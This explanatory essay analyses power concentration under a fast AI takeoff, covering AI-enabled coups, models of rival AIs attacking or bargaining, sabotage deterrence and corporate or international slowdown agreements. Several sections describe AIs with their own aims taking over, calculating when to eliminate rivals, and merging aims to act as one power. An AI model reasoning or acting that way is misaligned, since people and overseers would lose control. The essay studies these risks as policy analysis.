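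Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that companies audit their models for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several outside parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. A hard takeoff would weaken this last safeguard, because the second-best supplier's AI might not be able to detect what the best supplier's AI was doing.

The plotters might not end up in charge either. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* points out that people who use AI to seize power have to trust it, and can't easily have others control it at the same time. If the AI had aims of its own, the plotters would have removed the main obstacle to an AI takeover.

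In November 2026 Christiano, now a member of OpenAI's board but speaking personally, said there was a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls a timetable this short an outlier, even among people who worry about such risks.

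### One surviving AI or several

If several projects finish close together, their AIs might coexist or one might eliminate the rest. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein analyse this in *The Polarity Problem*. In their simplest model, the leading AI completes a takeoff of length $T$ and then spends time $a$ preparing an attack that would permanently disable its rival. The rival begins its own takeoff later, by the lead time $L$, and then spends time $d$ preparing a defence. The leader wins if

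$$T + a < L + T + d, \quad \text{or} \quad a < L + d.$$

The length of the takeoff cancels out, so only the other three durations matter.

| Lead time | Time to attack | Time to defend | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 30 days | 60 days | One winner |
| 10 days | 30 days | 60 days | One winner |
| 10 days | 30 days | 5 days | Both survive |
| 120 days | 3 years | 60 days | Both survive |

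A rival only ten days behind can still lose if defence is slow. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give the example of someone who is fairly confident that the leader will be months ahead, that an attack will take days and that defence will take about half as long. On the probabilities they assign to this view, the chance of a single winner is at least 92%.

This would refute Bostrom, who thought the length of the takeoff was crucial, only if both projects' takeoffs were equally long. If the rival copies some of the leader's work and finishes its takeoff in 20% less time, it gains about four days in a three-week takeoff. In a five-year takeoff it gains a year, which is enough to overtake a leader that began six months earlier.

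The model also assumes that timing alone decides whether an attack succeeds. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the shape of the takeoff could matter again if the chance of success depended on how much more capable the attacker was. That dependence seems more realistic, and a lead of the same length gives the attacker a much larger advantage in capability in a fast takeoff than in a slow one.

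An AI that could win might still choose not to attack. Let it value victory at $V$, a failed attack at $F$, and leaving its rival alone at $N$. It has reason to attack if its chance of success is above

$$\frac{N-F}{V-F}.$$

With $V=100$, $N=60$ and $F=50$, a 20% chance of success is enough to justify an attack. If retaliation would lower $F$ to −200, the AI needs an 87% chance. Having more rivals also discourages attack. An AI with a 90% chance of beating each of ten rivals has only a 35% chance of beating them all, if the chances are independent. An AI that doesn't know whether it is the leader has another reason to build a defence rather than attack.

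The AIs might also bargain, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that a bargain would hold, because the leader could accept concessions and still attack later. If AIs could make promises they could not break, they might avoid war. They might also combine their aims and act as one, and everyone else would then face a single power.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that several surviving AIs would be safer for people than one. If each AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values, a single winner probably won't share them, but about ten out of a hundred survivors will. With many survivors, people might also have some influence as members of a coalition, as small states do. The main counterargument is that the AIs might fight a long war and people might die as bystanders.

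The thought experiment also depends on the AIs' values being independent. If companies train their models in similar ways, nearly all the models might share human values or nearly none might, and a hundred AIs would then be hardly safer than one. More projects would also make it harder to prevent dangerous AI from being built, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are unsure whether adding projects would make people safer overall.

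### Sabotage

A country that couldn't catch up with the leader might try to stop it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) argue that states would answer a rival's bid for AI dominance with sabotage, from cyberattacks on training runs to physical strikes on data centres. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. If every state expects others to sabotage any project that threatens them, no state gains much by rushing ahead.

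Jason Ross Arnold (2025) objects in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that the threat works only if rivals notice the project in time. A software feedback loop can run on chips that a company already owns, so there may be no new building for a satellite to photograph. The gap between rivals might also give little warning, because it can stay almost unchanged for months before it widens sharply. A rival would have to choose between attacking early on weak evidence and attacking late, when an attack might no longer work. A mistaken early attack could start a war between nuclear powers.

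Sabotage also does less damage to a leader whose advantage is mostly software. Suppose the leader has ten times as many chips as its rival and software that is twice as efficient, so it can do 20 times as much AI work. If the rival destroys 90% of the leader's chips, the leader can do only twice as much. If the leader's software is already 40 times as efficient, it can still do 40 times as much after the same attack.

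Deterrence could therefore prevent a winner early in a takeoff, if states could see what their rivals were doing. Chan and colleagues suggest that countries share early warning signs and say whether and how they would try to deter others from scaling up automated AI research. None of this would protect a country from a coup by its own officials, who could use the AI without threatening anyone abroad.

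### When defence keeps up

A leader with superhuman AI might still fail to win if AI helped defenders as much as attackers. In computer security, the balance between them may change as both sides put in more effort, an idea Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein take from Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe.

Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find some at random. The defender fixes every flaw it finds.

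| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can still use, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

More effort helps the attacker at first and the defender later. A hard takeoff might shorten the dangerous middle period to weeks, but an attack could still come during those weeks. Real defenders also don't know how many flaws there are. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, but that count doesn't show how many remain.

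The table is based on the assumption that both sides have equally good AI. If the leader's AI finds all 100 flaws in a system and the defender's finds only 90, the leader can still exploit the other ten, and one may be enough for an attack to succeed. Defence therefore keeps up only if defenders get AI close to the leader's, which depends on diffusion. Even then, defence may fail against biological attacks, because a vaccine takes much longer than a virus to reach everyone.

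A country can also protect itself without stopping every attack. Nuclear submarines deter an enemy because some would probably survive an attack and retaliate. To prevent that, the leader would have to disable nearly all the submarines at once, or the systems that send them orders. A superhuman AI might find a way to do this, but it would have few chances to test the plan beforehand.

### Factories take time on both sides

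AI might design a new weapon in a day, but factories would still have to build it. Suppose the takeoff lasts six months, the leader then needs three years to build weapons that could defeat its rival, and the rival is four months behind. If the rival's defences also take three years to build, the leader still finishes its weapons four months before the rival finishes its defences. The three-year delay cancels out, as the length of the takeoff did in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model. To survive, the rival must already have a defence or be able to build one in less than 32 months.

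Long construction times also give the rival years to complete its own takeoff, steal the leader's designs or find allies. Factories are much easier to see than software, so sabotage becomes more practical once the leader starts building them.

People disagree about how long this stage would last. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, expects AI systems that emerge from the feedback loop to develop new weapons very quickly and defeat humanity easily in a conflict. But experiments and supply chains could still hold such systems back. Chan and colleagues also note that AI may become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics and hacking, long before it is superhuman generally.

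Physical delays matter less to an actor who can take control of existing weapons. Chan and colleagues warn that someone with secret access to the best AI could use it to persuade key decision-makers. A president who already commands an army, or an adviser who can manipulate the president, doesn't have to wait for factories. Physical delays therefore protect better against a company or an escaped AI than against a coup.

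### Agreeing to slow down

The leaders could also choose to go more slowly. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models. On 30 November he announced several steps that Anthropic would take by itself, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026):

- Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment.
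- For 14 days after training each new frontier model, it will not use the model for research on making AI more capable. Safety research is exempt.
- It is holding back the general release of some newer models until its filters against misuse improve.
- It is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, and has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

Delaying one training run while the rest of Anthropic's research continues may make almost no difference to when dangerous AI arrives. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports the AI Futures Project's median estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though the forecasters think this is slightly too low.

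The waiting period would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept to it throughout the takeoff. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates how much each version would delay the automation of AI research and of nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) does the same for superintelligence.

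| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI does all AI research | about 2 weeks | about 2 months, for 60 to 90 days |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months, for 60 to 90 days |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days, for 60 days |

All these estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so they don't confirm one another. The effects are modest because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain a year or two.

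If only one company waits, the effect on power depends on which company is next in line. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A delay of 37 days could therefore use up a good part of a company's lead. If a rival overtook it, there would still be a leader, but it would be a less cautious company.

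Holding back releases protects people from misuse, but it can also concentrate power a little more. It lengthens the time in which only the company and its chosen customers can use the best model, without slowing the company's own research.

Outsiders also can't check what Anthropic has done. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. It adds that Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month.

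### Binding the other leaders

An agreement would do more to prevent a single winner if it covered every project near the front. The closest thing so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The companies agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. But NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't settle who chooses the auditors. The accord also sets no limit on how fast a company may improve its AI.

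Competition makes such a limit hard to adopt. In an open letter that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of AI companies wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed for a joint slowdown, but did not ask for an immediate one. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

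The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes that the United States and China jointly pause frontier research for a couple of years, with elaborate checks against cheating. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* likens parts of the plan to a fairy tale, because world leaders would have to set aside politics and personal interest. The two countries have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which might reduce misunderstandings but wouldn't slow AI development.

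ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that the United States could probably slow down alone without losing its lead. It estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than any American lead, and so expects that China would have to join the slowdown. Both could be right, since a lead of several months might allow a short delay but not a long one.

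Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that this doesn't make clear whether Amodei would want a pause that everyone joined.

An agreement strong enough to stop every country from racing would need an authority that none of them could defy. On matters of AI, that authority would be close to a singleton, though no company or state would be dominant. It would also need protection against abuse. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed controls to slow every company except a favoured one.

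### Several powers and everyone else

Suppose a hard takeoff leaves two companies and two governments with equally good AI, and none of them can defeat the others. Most people could still be without power. Each of the four might control its own territory or customers as completely as a singleton would, and a small group might have seized control inside each.

Competition between the four would help other people only if the four needed something from them or they could leave. Small states have influence in coalitions because they can offer votes, ports and soldiers. If AI and robots did all the work and fighting, most people would have much less to offer. A customer could threaten to switch to the other AI company, but a citizen could leave a country only if another country would take them.

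Distributed augmentation would also require people outside the ruling groups to have abilities that nobody could easily take away. Wide access to AI tools would be a start, if the tools were good enough to challenge the people in charge. Chan and colleagues recommend giving citizens timely access to AI that can help them detect, document and contest unlawful uses of AI. In a hard takeoff, such a tool might be useless if it arrived six months late. A stable balance between the four powers could give implants and other slow forms of augmentation the years they need, but at least one power would have to be willing to make its own people harder to control.
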